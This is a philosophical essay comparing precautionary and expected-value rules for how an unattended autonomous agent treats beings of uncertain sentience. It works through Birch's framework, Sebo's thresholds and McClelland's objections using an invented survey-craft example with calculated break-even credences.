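# Precaution or expected value: how an autonomous agent should treat beings that may or may not be able to suffer

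## The decision problem and the two rules

The ethics of uncertain sentience deals with how to treat a being when nobody can tell whether it feels anything. Familiar cases include crabs, insects, fish and patients who stay unresponsive after a brain injury, and philosophers now also discuss AI systems. Much of this writing is about decisions made by humans, such as those in a government or a hospital. If they get the question wrong, they can debate it, look at new evidence and change the policy. An autonomous machine whose settings no human can reach may have to keep the rule its makers gave it. Philosophers mostly defend either a rule of precaution or a rule of expected value.

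### What the agent does not know

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It requires a point of view, which Jonathan Birch (2024) illustrates in *The Edge of Sentience* with a child running after a ball. The child has sensations and emotions, while there is nothing it feels like to be the ball. Sentience doesn't require intelligence, because a being can be in pain without being able to reflect on it. But consciousness alone is not enough. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, gives the example of David Chalmers's imaginary "Vulcans", who are conscious but not sentient because they never find any of their experiences pleasant or unpleasant.

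A being has moral standing if it matters for its own sake. Jeff Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, compares a person with a painting. Slashing either may be wrong, but slashing a painting wrongs the people who care about it, whereas slashing a person wrongs that person. What gives a being standing is disputed. Candidates include rationality, life and membership of the human species, and McClelland works with the view that a being has standing if and only if it is sentient. Sebo's chapter needs only the weaker premise that sentience is sufficient. That premise is enough to create the problem, because it means that any being that can suffer has a claim on an agent about to harm it.

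A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, here the belief that a being is sentient. A credence of 0.1 describes the agent's information about the being, not how much the being can feel. The being may be fully capable of agony, or it may feel nothing.

We cannot directly observe whether another being suffers, which is part of what philosophers call the problem of other minds. I usually know what I feel without inferring it, but I can learn what you feel only from what you say and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* entry stresses that this limit is more fundamental than our inability to observe the past. I cannot observe a past event because of my position in time, but someone placed earlier could have. No change of position would let me observe your pain. Even telepathy would fail, as A. J. Ayer pointed out, because any experience I had would be mine and not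 yours.

That leaves inference, and philosophers have relied mainly on two kinds. John Stuart Mill argued from analogy: other people have bodies like mine and behave as I do when I have feelings, so they probably have feelings too. Critics replied that this generalises from a single case and that nobody could ever check the conclusion. The more popular argument today is that minds, like electrons, are unobservable things that best explain what we do observe. Its defenders say that it can extend to species whose behaviour is unlike ours. But it works only when feeling explains the behaviour better than the alternatives do, and with a strange organism the alternatives are often good. Birch notes that much of what the human body does involves no feeling, from releasing hormones to making the tiny adjustments of grip that keep a cup from slipping. An organism that pulls back from heat might have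 only processes of that kind.

The opening article of the journal Animal Sentience observes that language helps a great deal with the difficulty of knowing what other humans feel, though the difficulty returns with infants and patients in a coma. For anything that cannot talk, evidence from behaviour and anatomy can raise or lower our credence that it is sentient, but no observation settles the question. Birch acknowledges on the blog of his publisher, Oxford University Press (2024), that nobody has a way to make this problem go away. McClelland is more pessimistic about AI, where researchers disagree even about which markers count as evidence, and doubts that better measurement will bring much confidence.

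### Two ways to be wrong

An agent in this position can make two mistakes. It can ignore a being that suffers, or it can protect one that does not.

Birch opens with a case of the former. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her carers gave her a breathing tube through the neck and a feeding tube but explained neither, because they wrongly presumed that she was unconscious. After she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she described how frightening the suction had been and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. Her case is unusual because the victim recovered and could describe what had happened. Crabs can't do that, so the same mistake about them could go undetected for centuries.

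Protecting a being that feels nothing can also harm others. In McClelland's example of AI, money spent on the comfort of insentient machines could have gone to beings who do suffer, and restraints on AI research might deprive many people of its benefits. Sebo accepts that this error does harm but still considers it worse to leave a sentient being unprotected, on the grounds that treating someone as an object is worse than treating something as a subject.

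That ranking is less secure as a general truth than it was at Bainbridge's bedside, where an explanation and some pain relief would have taken very little effort. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of recent books on the subject, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) quote Birch's claim that the harms of over-attributing sentience are "often much less serious". They reply that "often" still allows for many cases where the reverse is true, and that comparing the two errors properly requires estimates of how frequent and how severe each one is, which depend on the very science in dispute. In their test case, a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. We can't tell which choice is the cautious one until someone has said which error they most want to avoid.

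### Three principles, and two rules

Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, distinguishes three possible policies for when we are unsure whether a being is sentient. An incautionary principle permits us to treat the being as non-sentient. A precautionary principle requires us to treat it as sentient. An expected-value principle requires us to multiply our credence that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

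Sebo judges the incautionary principle less plausible than the other two, and the later chapter shows why. Suppose you are 90% confident in a theory of mind on which plants feel nothing and 10% confident in one on which they feel something. If you act as though plants certainly feel nothing, you ignore the 10%. We don't ignore other risks of that size, such as a 10% chance of a gas leak. Taken literally, the principle would also permit us to ignore other people's feelings, since nobody can check those either.

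A related but more defensible view is the caution that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find in Mill's defence of liberty, which favours leaving people free unless there is enough reason to believe that they are harming a sentient creature. On this view, people who want to ban a form of fishing have to provide the evidence, and the fishers don't have to prove that fish feel nothing. But requiring good evidence doesn't justify ignoring evidence that falls short of proof. Anyone who accepts this view still has to say how much evidence is enough, which is a question within the precautionary approach.

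The two rules come from the two surviving principles, with one amendment. A requirement to treat every being whose sentience is in doubt as fully sentient would be hard to follow, and Birch's framework requires only precautions proportionate to the risk. The precautionary rule is therefore that a being should receive proportionate protection if there is a realistic chance that it is sentient. The expected-value rule is that a being's interests count in proportion to the credence that it is sentient.

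A precautionary agent needs a threshold, meaning a level of evidence or credence at which protection starts, and a way to judge what is proportionate. An expected-value agent needs no threshold, because it gives a tiny credence a tiny weight, but it does need numbers for the credence and the stakes. Writers on animals had already divided along this line before Birch's book. In *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, Knutsson and Munthe (2017) found that some appealed to "erring on the side of caution" or the benefit of the doubt, while others worked with expected value. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read Sebo's book, *The Moral Circle* (2025), as neutral between the two, though they find its chapter titles precautionary.

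### What makes an agent unattended

An agent is unattended if, once it is acting, no human can change its thresholds, its credences or the weight it gives to each kind of gain or loss. This is easy to confuse with two other conditions that often accompany it.

One of these is that nobody can answer a question in time. A machine with its thresholds stored in read-only memory and a good radio link could still describe a strange organism to a control room and follow the advice it received, even though no one could change its settings. If operators could rewrite all of a machine's settings but a reply took two days, they could change its threshold for next week but couldn't help with a choice it had to make within the hour.

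The other condition is whether the agent can change its own settings. One machine might update its credence as its instruments collect evidence but keep the threshold and weights its makers set. Another might be able to change all three, and a third might be unable to change any of them. An agent that can revise its settings can correct its makers' mistakes, but it can also replace a sound setting with a bad one when no human is in a position to reverse the change.

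These three limits should be kept separate because they have different effects. Under Birch's framework, informed and inclusive democratic processes, such as a citizens' panel, judge proportionality and revisit their decisions periodically and whenever significant new evidence appears. An agent that cannot get an answer in time cannot consult a panel about the case at hand. If nobody can change the agent's settings, a panel that later changed its mind could not use them to correct the agent. If the agent also cannot revise itself, it will keep applying its old credence to an organism even after its own instruments have collected good evidence against that credence.

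### If digital minds had to decide about us

Humans usually discuss these rules from the decider's point of view. Sebo's *The Moral Circle* closes with a thought experiment from the point of view of a being whose moral status is in doubt, and *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (Sebo, 2024) retells it. You are born into a future in which digital minds hold power over biological minds. Those in power cannot tell whether creatures like you matter morally, or whether they have any duties to you. Should they assume that you have no moral significance, full significance, or partial significance? The thought experiment follows John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it.

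The three assumptions roughly match Sebo's three principles from 2018. It is hard to imagine a human voting for the first, because we know that we suffer. We could tell the digital minds this, but they could reasonably wonder whether our words came from a feeling or from some mechanism that produces such words without one. We have roughly the same doubt about crabs, except that crabs can't tell us that they suffer.

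It is less obvious which of the two rules we would want digital minds to follow. Precaution appeals to anyone at another's mercy, because a ruler's growing doubts would not by themselves end the protection as long as humans stayed above the threshold. But the protection would only have to be proportionate, and the digital minds would decide what was proportionate. If their credence that we can suffer fell below the threshold, we might get no protection. Under the expected-value rule, even very sceptical rulers would have to give our interests some weight, though perhaps not much. With a credence of one in ten, they would give a human's pain a tenth of the weight of an equal pain they were sure about, and if they had large interests of their own, those might outweigh ours every time.

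A cautious ruler would benefit other beings as well as humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a visitor from space with our science and our range of ethical views, who must balance the interests of every being on Earth that might be sentient, erring on the side of protection. Given how many insects there are, they doubt that the visitor would prioritize humans as much as a panel of humans would. Sebo offers the digital-minds case as a way to encourage some impartiality. The case counts heavily against the incautionary principle, but less clearly in favor of either of its rivals.

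### The survey craft

A small invented case makes it possible to run both rules on the same facts. All its numbers are made up.

An unattended craft must carry out a survey from one of two sites. The near site has 1,000,000 organisms of an unfamiliar kind. The far site has none, but using it means an extra loss of 10 units. Units measure every gain and loss in the example on a common scale, so this loss is as bad as 10 units of suffering. Real cases have no such scale. If the organisms are sentient, using the near site does 0.001 units of harm to each, or 1,000 units in all. If they are not sentient, it does no harm. The organisms are all of one kind, so in this example either all of them are sentient or none is. The craft's credence that they are sentient is 0.02.

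| | Organisms are sentient (credence 0.02) | Organisms are not sentient (credence 0.98) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near site | 1,000 units of harm | No loss |
| Far site | 10 units of cost | 10 units of cost |

No single organism stands to lose anything close to 10 units. The harm in the example is large only because it is added up across the million organisms, and Sebo notes that philosophers disagree about whether large groups matter more than small ones.

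No human can change the craft's settings, and no reply can reach it before it must choose a site. The basic case does not specify whether the craft can revise its own credence, threshold or weights, and versions of the case can differ on this.

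## How the precautionary rule reaches a decision

To apply the precautionary rule, the survey craft has to decide whether the evidence that the organisms can suffer is strong enough to matter and, if it is, how much to give up to protect them. Birch treats these as separate judgements. Scientists can say a good deal about the evidence, but how much to give up depends on values, and he denies that scientists, or even professional ethicists, have special authority over those.

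### The 2017 version

The framework began as advice to lawmakers. Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, found it unclear what the common advice to give animals the benefit of the doubt meant for the burden of proof. He proposed that uncertainty about an animal's sentience should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm to it. He wanted lawmakers to extend animal welfare law to a whole order of animals if sound experiments had found statistically significant evidence of one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. An order is a broad group, such as the one that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps.

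Several commentators thought that a single indicator was not enough evidence. Birch (2017), in *Refining the precautionary framework*, conceded that when there is evidence of only one indicator, lawmakers might fund urgent research instead of granting protection at once. They would have to review the case soon afterwards, and if no significant evidence had emerged either way, the presumption would favour protection. He would not accept anecdotes as evidence, because food producers, laboratory researchers and animal welfare scientists all have interests or values at stake. Each group will doubt the others' anecdotes, and there is no objective standard for deciding which to trust.

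In the 2024 book, Birch keeps the low bar but drops the one-indicator formula because he thinks different kinds of being need different criteria. He also explains in much more detail which theories of sentience a policymaker has to consider.

### Which theories to take seriously

Birch starts from the "zone of reasonable disagreement." In Sebo's summary, a person is reasonable if they respond to evidence and argument, and an idea is reasonable if such a person could still hold it after considering what is known. This standard excludes baseless claims, dogmatic loyalty to refuted ones, and abhorrent values such as sadism. It still allows many views, including that consciousness depends on a particular substance or on a particular kind of processing, and that moral standing comes from sentience, from agency or even from life.

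Nobody could base a policy on everything in that zone at once, so Birch narrows the range for practical purposes. He lists five positions on what sentience requires in a brain:

1. mechanisms that only primates have
2. mechanisms of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, so that only mammals qualify
3. the neocortex or something that does a similar job, such as the pallium in birds
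4. the midbrain, a much older structure, though only in vertebrates
5. the midbrain or something that does a similar job, such as the central complex in insects

Scientists disagree about which of these is right. Birch proposes that they could still agree that each is a realistic possibility, and that more extreme views in either direction have too little evidence to be considered in a grave decision. One such view is that sentience requires language, but people who lose language after a brain injury and later recover it can often vividly describe what they experienced in between. Another would place sentience in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, because it has 69 billion neurons and the cortex has only 16 billion. But people born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements, while their minds can otherwise develop normally.

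Birch thinks we can be confident enough to set these views aside in practice, though he doesn't claim certainty that they are false. He thinks we already do this in some of our gravest decisions. For example, doctors remove organs from brain-dead donors, and courts do not consider the argument that the donor's living tissue might still feel something.

### Candidates and investigation priorities

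A being qualifies for protection only if there is evidence about that being in particular. It is not enough that one of the five positions would allow it to be sentient. Birch's definition of a sentience candidate requires evidence that implies a realistic possibility of sentience, one that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the being. The evidence must also be rich enough for us to identify the risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

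A "realistic possibility" of sentience requires positive evidence, but not enough to show that the being is probably sentient. If it were enough that nobody could conclusively rule sentience out, everything would qualify, because our theories are too immature to rule it out for anything. "Irresponsible" is a moral word, so calling a being a candidate is partly a value judgement, as Birch acknowledges.

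A being can fail to qualify as a candidate because there is clear evidence that it has nothing like a midbrain or a forebrain, or because there is hardly any evidence about it. Birch calls a poorly understood being an investigation priority if further research could plausibly show it to be a candidate and if human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. He does not count such beings as candidates yet, because we would be guessing at what might help them. On his reading of the evidence, adult insects, crabs and octopuses are candidates, while spiders, snails, nematode worms and insect larvae are investigation priorities.

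Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends asking whether a being is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of whether it is sentient. We can answer that question with the evidence we have, and people who hold different theories of consciousness can agree on the answer.

### Why a duty and not a general principle of precaution

A realistic possibility of suffering creates an obligation only if some moral premise connects the two. Birch argues from a duty that nearly everyone already accepts, rather than treating sentience as one more case of a general precautionary principle of the kind that people apply to climate change or new chemicals.

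Birch's Framework Principle 1 is that we ought, at minimum, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the precautions against it fall short of what is proportionate. Utilitarians, Kantians, Jains and Christians would explain this duty differently, but all of them can endorse it. Some earlier attempts at a consensus principle required people to minimise animal suffering as far as reasonably possible. Birch thinks people don't agree on a duty that strong. It is reasonably possible to stop driving, which would spare the animals that cars hit, but there is no consensus that we must.

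Framework Principle 2 extends the duty to beings whose sentience is in doubt, and Birch argues that it binds even people who believe the being can't suffer. A cook who boils crabs alive because he thinks they feel nothing is negligent if he has never looked at the evidence, and reckless if he knows the evidence but won't take proportionate precautions. If crabs do suffer, he has caused gratuitous suffering in either case, even though he didn't mean to. Anyone whose decision puts a sentience candidate at risk must therefore consider which precautions would be proportionate, and may conclude that none would be. Birch says that if dust mites turned out to be sentience candidates, we might decide that there was nothing proportionate we could do for them.

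Framework Principle 3 leaves judgements of proportionality to informed, democratic and inclusive processes, such as the citizens' panels already mentioned.

Someone who rejects precautionary thinking about the climate and public health can consistently accept all of this. It also helps Birch answer a standard objection that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pressed. The objection is that a precautionary principle both requires and forbids the same action, because every precaution creates risks of its own. The philosopher Colin Klein applied it to crabs and their relatives. Precaution seems to favour stopping experiments on them because they may be sentient, but also continuing because the experiments might help to cure cancer. Birch replied in 2017 that his principle requires neither. It brings the animals under welfare law, which still allows research on them. I think this answers Klein's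 example, but only because welfare law is a moderate response. An agent that can only harm the beings or leave them alone has no such middle course, and still faces the conflict as a question about proportionality.

Birch does share one commitment with every precautionary principle. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the many such principles, which address different problems, are united by the norm that scientific uncertainty should never paralyse policymaking. Framework Principle 2 incorporates this norm by requiring us to reach a decision and not leave the matter open indefinitely. The case of crabs shows why this matters. In 2005 a European expert panel recommended protecting decapods, the order that includes crabs and lobsters, based on experiments in which opiates seemed to dull the animals' pain. Governments didn't act. Researchers later failed to replicate the effect in another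 species of crab, but their laboratory found better evidence of other kinds, including signs that hermit crabs weigh an electric shock against other things they want. By 2017 neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom had responded to that evidence either. Such results are always tentative, and for twelve years this had served as a reason to do nothing.

A craft with an hour to choose a site can't put off its decision like that, but it can make the same mistake more quickly by assuming that a being can't suffer because no one has established that it can.

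Birch admits that building on consensus makes his principles thin, because anything stronger would lose some of the people he wants to keep. Sebo reports a stronger objection from John Adenitire, that if everyone with a reasonable view must accept a framework as fair, those whose reasonable views favour the status quo get a veto. This seems right to me about politics, but it is less of a problem for a craft's designer, who could treat the shared duty as a minimum and add to it.

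### The four tests of proportionality

Birch breaks proportionality down into four tests, which he abbreviates as PARC. They apply in order to each precaution on the table.

A precaution is *permissible in principle* if it is compatible with human rights law and with the shared moral values of the people deciding. Few proposals should fail this test. Even COVID-19 lockdowns, which suspended important rights, would have remained open for discussion.

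A precaution is *adequate* if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. When no option can do that, an adequate precaution is one that reduces the risk as much as any permissible option can.

A precaution is *reasonably necessary* if it imposes no burdens beyond those needed to make it adequate. In 2018 the European Union banned three neonicotinoid pesticides because of credible evidence linking them to the collapse of bee colonies. Banning all synthetic pesticides would have gone further than that threat seemed to require.

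Finally, a precaution is *consistent* if we can reconcile it with how we treat other risks, including any it creates. Closing schools slows a virus but harms children, and that harm might be serious enough to call for the opposite precaution, keeping schools open. We can still depart from precedent, but we have to justify doing so.

A ban on boiling crabs alive without stunning them first, which Birch puts forward as proportionate, shows how the tests would apply. The ban violates nobody's rights, and it removes much of the risk of a slow and painful death. A ban on eating crab would remove more of that risk but impose a far greater burden, so it is unnecessary if stunning brings the risk down to an acceptable level. Requiring stunning is also consistent with how we treat vertebrates, since boiling one alive would breach even minimal welfare standards.

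The result depends heavily on what counts as "acceptable", which Birch deliberately doesn't define. He describes PARC as a procedure, not a decision rule, so two panels could apply the same tests to the same facts and reach different results. Panels can use cost-benefit analyses to inform their discussion, but not to settle it.

### What the evidence does

In 2021 Birch led a team that reviewed the evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government, which then took the team's advice to include them in its animal welfare law. The review used eight criteria. The first four concern the nervous system and the rest concern behaviour:

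1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, or similar chemicals in its own body, change how it responds to harm.
5. It trades off harm against reward, for example by putting up with more of a bad stimulus to keep something valuable.
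6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending or guarding the site of a wound.
7. It learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral cues and finds new ways to avoid them.
8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers.

If an animal meets five of these with high or very high confidence, the team counts that as strong evidence of sentience for the purpose of welfare law. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues warned in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (2025) that "strong" is easy to misread. Nobody claims that meeting five criteria proves sentience, or even makes it more likely than not. Unconscious humans meet four of them. Rats without their higher brain regions still protect themselves flexibly, and cats in that condition still show basic forms of associative learning. The threshold is deliberately low enough to admit some false positives, so that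 fewer sentient animals are left unprotected.

That purpose doesn't explain why the number is five. Fischer and colleagues defend it with a historical example. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including birds. Judged only by the research available in 1969, birds would have met three of the eight criteria with high confidence. Adult flies and cockroaches now meet six. Their argument is that if we approve of the decision about birds, we can hardly object that five is too few.

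One objection is that we approve because birds were always likely to be sentient, whatever the published studies showed. Fischer and colleagues answer that this was much less obvious at the time. Behaviourism was still influential in psychology, and many people thought that consciousness required language or a neocortex, neither of which birds have. That is a fair answer, but the precedent supports less than it seems to, because the law left out birds used in research and agriculture and so avoided the burdens that the most disputed protections would impose. At most, it shows that three criteria can justify some protection when the burden is fairly small.

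Because precautions have drawbacks, Fischer and colleagues also suggest refining the framework to reduce false positives. The original checklist gives every criterion equal weight, although its developers don't think the criteria are equally informative. The refinements might change which precautions an animal receives, but Fischer and colleagues consider them unlikely to change whether it should receive any.

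Evidence therefore determines whether a being reaches the precautionary rule's threshold, and it also matters when someone judges which measures are proportionate. Birch states that weak evidence cannot justify radical measures, and that experts who think the evidence is weak should tell the panel.

### Where to put the bar

Birch gives no numerical threshold, though one would be convenient for programming a machine. McClelland observes that Birch's test for candidacy is whether it would be irresponsible to ignore the chance that a being is sentient. For adequacy, Birch explicitly rejects a universal figure, such as a requirement to reduce the probability of harm to 10%. He thinks such a figure would be arbitrary and too insensitive to the details of particular cases, and that people have no agreed probabilities to compare with it.

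Birch gives some indication of where he would set the threshold. British government analysts use a scale on which "realistic possibility" starts at 40%, which he considers far too demanding. He also objects to calling a 5% probability a "remote chance", because one in twenty isn't that remote.

Sebo thinks we should give a being at least some moral consideration if there is at least a one in a thousand chance that it matters. He means this as the highest the threshold should be, and he leaves open whether a one in a million chance would also be enough. He thinks Birch has a higher threshold in mind, but suspects the difference is partly terminological. For Sebo, giving a being consideration may mean only researching it further, so he could say that a being merits consideration where Birch would call it an investigation priority. Sebo's figure also covers every way a being might matter, including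 agency without sentience. Below, I apply it only to sentience.

Suppose the makers of the survey craft have to turn "irresponsible to ignore" into a number, and choose 0.05. The craft's credence of 0.02 is below that threshold, so the organisms get no protection. The craft uses the near site and avoids the loss of 10 units. If the organisms are sentient, they suffer 1,000 units of harm.

The same credence is twenty times Sebo's bar of 0.001, so the craft must then assess whether using the far site is proportionate. Using it is permissible, and it is adequate because no organisms live there. With only two sites, there is no less burdensome precaution, and the example includes no new risk at the far site. If the makers consider a loss of 10 units justified to remove a risk of 1,000, the craft goes to the far site.

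| Bar | Credence | Does protection start? | Site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | No | Near |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | Yes | Far, if the 10-unit cost is proportionate |

The organisms, the evidence and the possible harm are the same in both rows. The bar is different, and the makers had to choose it without much guidance. Below the bar, the size of the harm doesn't affect the decision. With a bar of 0.05, the craft would choose the near site even if a billion organisms lived there.

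Birch could fairly object that this misapplies his framework. A credence of 0.02 could come from modest but real evidence of sentience, or it could be a guess about an organism nobody has studied. If it is a guess, the organisms might be an investigation priority rather than a sentience candidate, whether or not 0.02 clears the bar. He could also say that whether a risk is irresponsible to ignore depends on the stakes, so a sensible person would lower the bar for a billion organisms.

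But a bar that moves with the stakes makes the rule look a lot like expected value. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 2017 that expected value is what justifies precaution. He reasoned that ignoring a sentient animal usually does far more harm than protecting a non-sentient one, so we should start protecting animals at a very low probability of sentience, and how low depends on how unequal the two harms are. Birch was sympathetic but gave two reasons to keep the rules separate. He wanted a principle that people could accept without being utilitarians, and he doubted that there is a common scale for comparing a crab's suffering with, say, higher food prices and lost jobs. A fixed bar lets people act before they have settled whether such a scale exists. The survey craft has a common scale by stipulation, so it can't appeal to the second reason, though a real agent probably could.

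### Does the standard take sides?

Birch wants his framework to be usable by people whatever they believe about consciousness. In a 2026 commentary, *Walking the Tightrope*, the philosopher Farhan Lakhany argues that a framework that neutral can't guide decisions. Birch places biopsychism, the view that all living organisms are conscious, within the zone of reasonable disagreement. Yet plants and single-celled organisms fail his practical criteria because they lack kinds of evidence that a biopsychist considers irrelevant. If Birch keeps the broad standard, all life qualifies and the framework gives no guidance. If he insists on his kind of scientific evidence, he makes the theoretical commitment he was trying to avoid.

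Birch replies in his book that a biopsychist can believe that bacteria feel something while admitting that this is speculative, and can agree that governments shouldn't act on speculation. The framework would then be used only to decide which views have enough evidence to guide policy today, not what consciousness is. New evidence could also change which views qualify. In his 2017 reply, Birch discussed *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that bends away from a stream of irritating particles, then tries to drive them off, and finally detaches itself and swims away. One biologist had the impression that well-fed specimens put up with the particles for longer, which would resemble a trade-off between harm and reward. Birch treated this as a hypothesis to test. If experiments confirmed it, he would want more research funded urgently. If further indicators turned up, people would have to choose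 between giving *Stentor* some protection and dropping those indicators from the list.

Lakhany has a point about that last choice. Removing an indicator from the list because organisms without nervous systems met it would take a side against biopsychism, and a biopsychist who considers the view well supported will not agree that it is speculative. Any rule that guides action has to exclude some theories, so I think the better defence is to concede that the framework is neutral only among theories that meet a certain standard of evidence, and to defend that standard.

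The other half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Even if every living thing were a candidate, the PARC tests would still apply, and they would usually lead to doing nothing about bacteria, as in the dust mite example. All of the framework's guidance would then come from proportionality rather than the threshold. Birch would dislike this because people who think their immune systems kill billions of sentient bacteria every day may conclude that there is no point in worrying about fish.

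Lakhany's dilemma is harder for the survey craft than for a government, because Birch's five positions describe the brains of animals on Earth. Two of them allow for other structures that do a similar job, but someone has to decide what counts as similar in an organism with an unfamiliar body. A strict standard would exclude the organisms before the craft had observed how they behave.

### When nobody can tell which side of the bar a being is on

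McClelland objects to using any threshold at all. People disagree about the markers of consciousness in AI, including how much weight each one deserves and whether markers drawn from animals apply to machines at all. Any estimate of the probability that a system is sentient will have a wide margin of error. If that margin includes the threshold, we can't say with confidence whether the system should get protection. McClelland attributes these wide margins to the "hard problem" of explaining why any physical process comes with experience, and he sees little prospect of progress on it.

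How much this uncertainty matters depends on where the bar is. Suppose the craft can only narrow its credence to somewhere between 0.005 and 0.08. It can't tell whether protection should start if the bar is 0.05, but it can if the bar is 0.001, because the whole range is above that. The lower bar works better here. However, the same problem will arise for other beings, perhaps plants or microbes, whose range includes 0.001.

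Another answer is to avoid probabilities. The five-of-eight threshold counts criteria, and researchers can usually establish whether an animal tends its wounds without having a theory of consciousness. This works reasonably well for animals, because they resemble us in origin and construction, but less well for machines. In a commentary on Birch's 2017 paper, Shelley Adamo objected that AI can achieve some of the kinds of learning that people take as signs of sentience in animals. Adamo's 2016 article had given the example of an artificial neural network that controlled a small robotic rat and learned to find a platform in a water maze. Birch replied that we don't know that such machines feel nothing, so the example doesn't prove that the learning can occur without sentience. He may be right, but then people can draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour depending on what they already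 believed about machines, which is close to McClelland's complaint.

McClelland proposes asking instead whether a being has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Sentience requires both consciousness and valenced states, meaning states that feel good or bad, and this question lets us study the second requirement while ignoring the first. He compares it with asking whether sharks experience colour. We can say that they don't, without knowing whether they are conscious, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that a feeling can exist without anyone feeling it. McClelland replies that his question doesn't assume that it can, because it concerns only what a state would be like if it were conscious.

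This helps an agent decide only when a being has no valenced states, because then it isn't sentient and needs no precautions. If it does have them, McClelland sees two unsatisfactory options. We could protect every being with valenced states, but a great many machines might have them without being conscious, so we could waste a lot of effort. Or we could estimate how likely the being is to be conscious, which was the original difficulty. He concludes that his revision doesn't rescue the precautionary principle. For AI, he prefers to avoid building systems with valenced states.

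Several of the eight criteria already fit McClelland's question better than they fit the question of sentience. An animal that accepts a shock to keep something it wants, or that seeks out painkillers when injured, appears to have states that rank outcomes as better or worse. In his 2017 reply, Birch described negative feeling as the currency in which an animal measures its need to stop or flee. A sceptic can accept that an insect measures its needs in this way and still doubt that it feels anything. The criteria are good evidence that an animal has states that rank outcomes, but sentience also requires that the animal feel them, and how far the criteria support that depends on the theory of consciousness one accepts.

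The survey craft can't avoid the problem by not creating the beings, because the organisms already exist. It could still use the valence question as a filter. If its instruments showed that the organisms had nothing resembling a preference or an aversion, it could use the near site without estimating whether they were conscious. If they reliably avoided damage and gave up food to do so, the craft would need an estimate of the probability that they were conscious and a threshold for acting on it. Its choice between the sites would then again depend on whether its makers had set that threshold at 0.05 or 0.001.

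## How the expected-value rule reaches a decision

If the survey craft follows the expected-value rule, it estimates the harm it would do if the organisms were sentient, multiplies that harm by the probability that they are, and compares the result with what it would give up to protect them. Its makers therefore don't have to choose between a threshold of 0.05 and one of 0.001.

### The formula and the break-even credence

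Expected harm is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = *p* × *N* × *h*

Here *p* is the credence that the beings are sentient, *N* is how many of them there are, and *h* is the harm each would suffer if it were sentient. The expected harm at the near site is 0.02 × 1,000,000 × 0.001, or 20 units. Using the far site means giving up only 10 units, so the craft goes there.

The craft would choose differently if its credence fell below a break-even value. Protection is worthwhile when *p* × *N* × *h* is greater than *C*, the loss from protecting the beings. The break-even credence is therefore *C* ÷ (*N* × *h*), which is that loss divided by the total harm if the beings are sentient. For the craft this is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01, half its actual credence. The break-even credence resembles a threshold, but nobody has to choose it, and it changes with the loss and the stakes.

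| Organisms at near site | Harm if sentient | Expected harm at 0.02 | Break-even credence | Site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.01 | Far |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.1 | Near |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 | None | Near |

With 1,000 organisms, the craft would have to give up 10 units to prevent at most 1 unit of harm. The formula gives a break-even credence of 10, but no credence can be higher than 1, so the craft would use the near site even if it were certain that the organisms could suffer.

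In the case of 100,000 organisms, the expected-value rule and one strict form of precaution lead to different decisions. *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (Sebo and Long, 2023) describes a reading of the precautionary principle that assumes any harm with a non-negligible chance of occurring will occur, then asks whether the benefits outweigh it. If the craft follows this reading and treats a probability of 0.02 as non-negligible, it compares 100 units of harm with a loss of 10 and goes to the far site. Under the expected-value rule, it multiplies 100 by 0.02, compares the resulting 2 units with 10, and stays. Birch's proportionality tests don't require anyone to assume the worst, so a panel using them could choose either site.

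The expected-value rule can also favour a partial precaution. Suppose the craft could land slowly at the near site, which would halve the harm but add a loss of 2 units. At a credence of 0.02, the expected loss would be 20 units for a normal landing, 12 for a slow one and 10 for the far site, so the far site would be best. At 0.015, the losses would be 15, 9.5 and 10, so the slow landing would be best. Below 0.004, the craft would land normally. As the credence falls, the craft chooses weaker protection that sacrifices less, without a separate test of proportionality.

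Because the organisms are all of one kind, the craft will do either 1,000 units of harm or none, never the expected 20. If each organism instead had its own independent 2% chance of being sentient, about 20,000 of them would suffer, and the harm would almost certainly be close to 20 units. The expected-value rule treats these two situations alike, although risk-weighted variants do not.

### The case for multiplying

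*Ethical Extensionism under Uncertainty of Sentience* (Chan, 2011) starts from the premise that every living organism has a nonzero chance of being sentient. Any line between beings that count and beings that don't would therefore exclude some that might suffer. Chan argues that uncertainty about sentience can't justify excluding them, but should affect how strong our duties to them are. Those duties may often be minor, though Chan thinks we owe "lower" organisms much more concern than they usually get.

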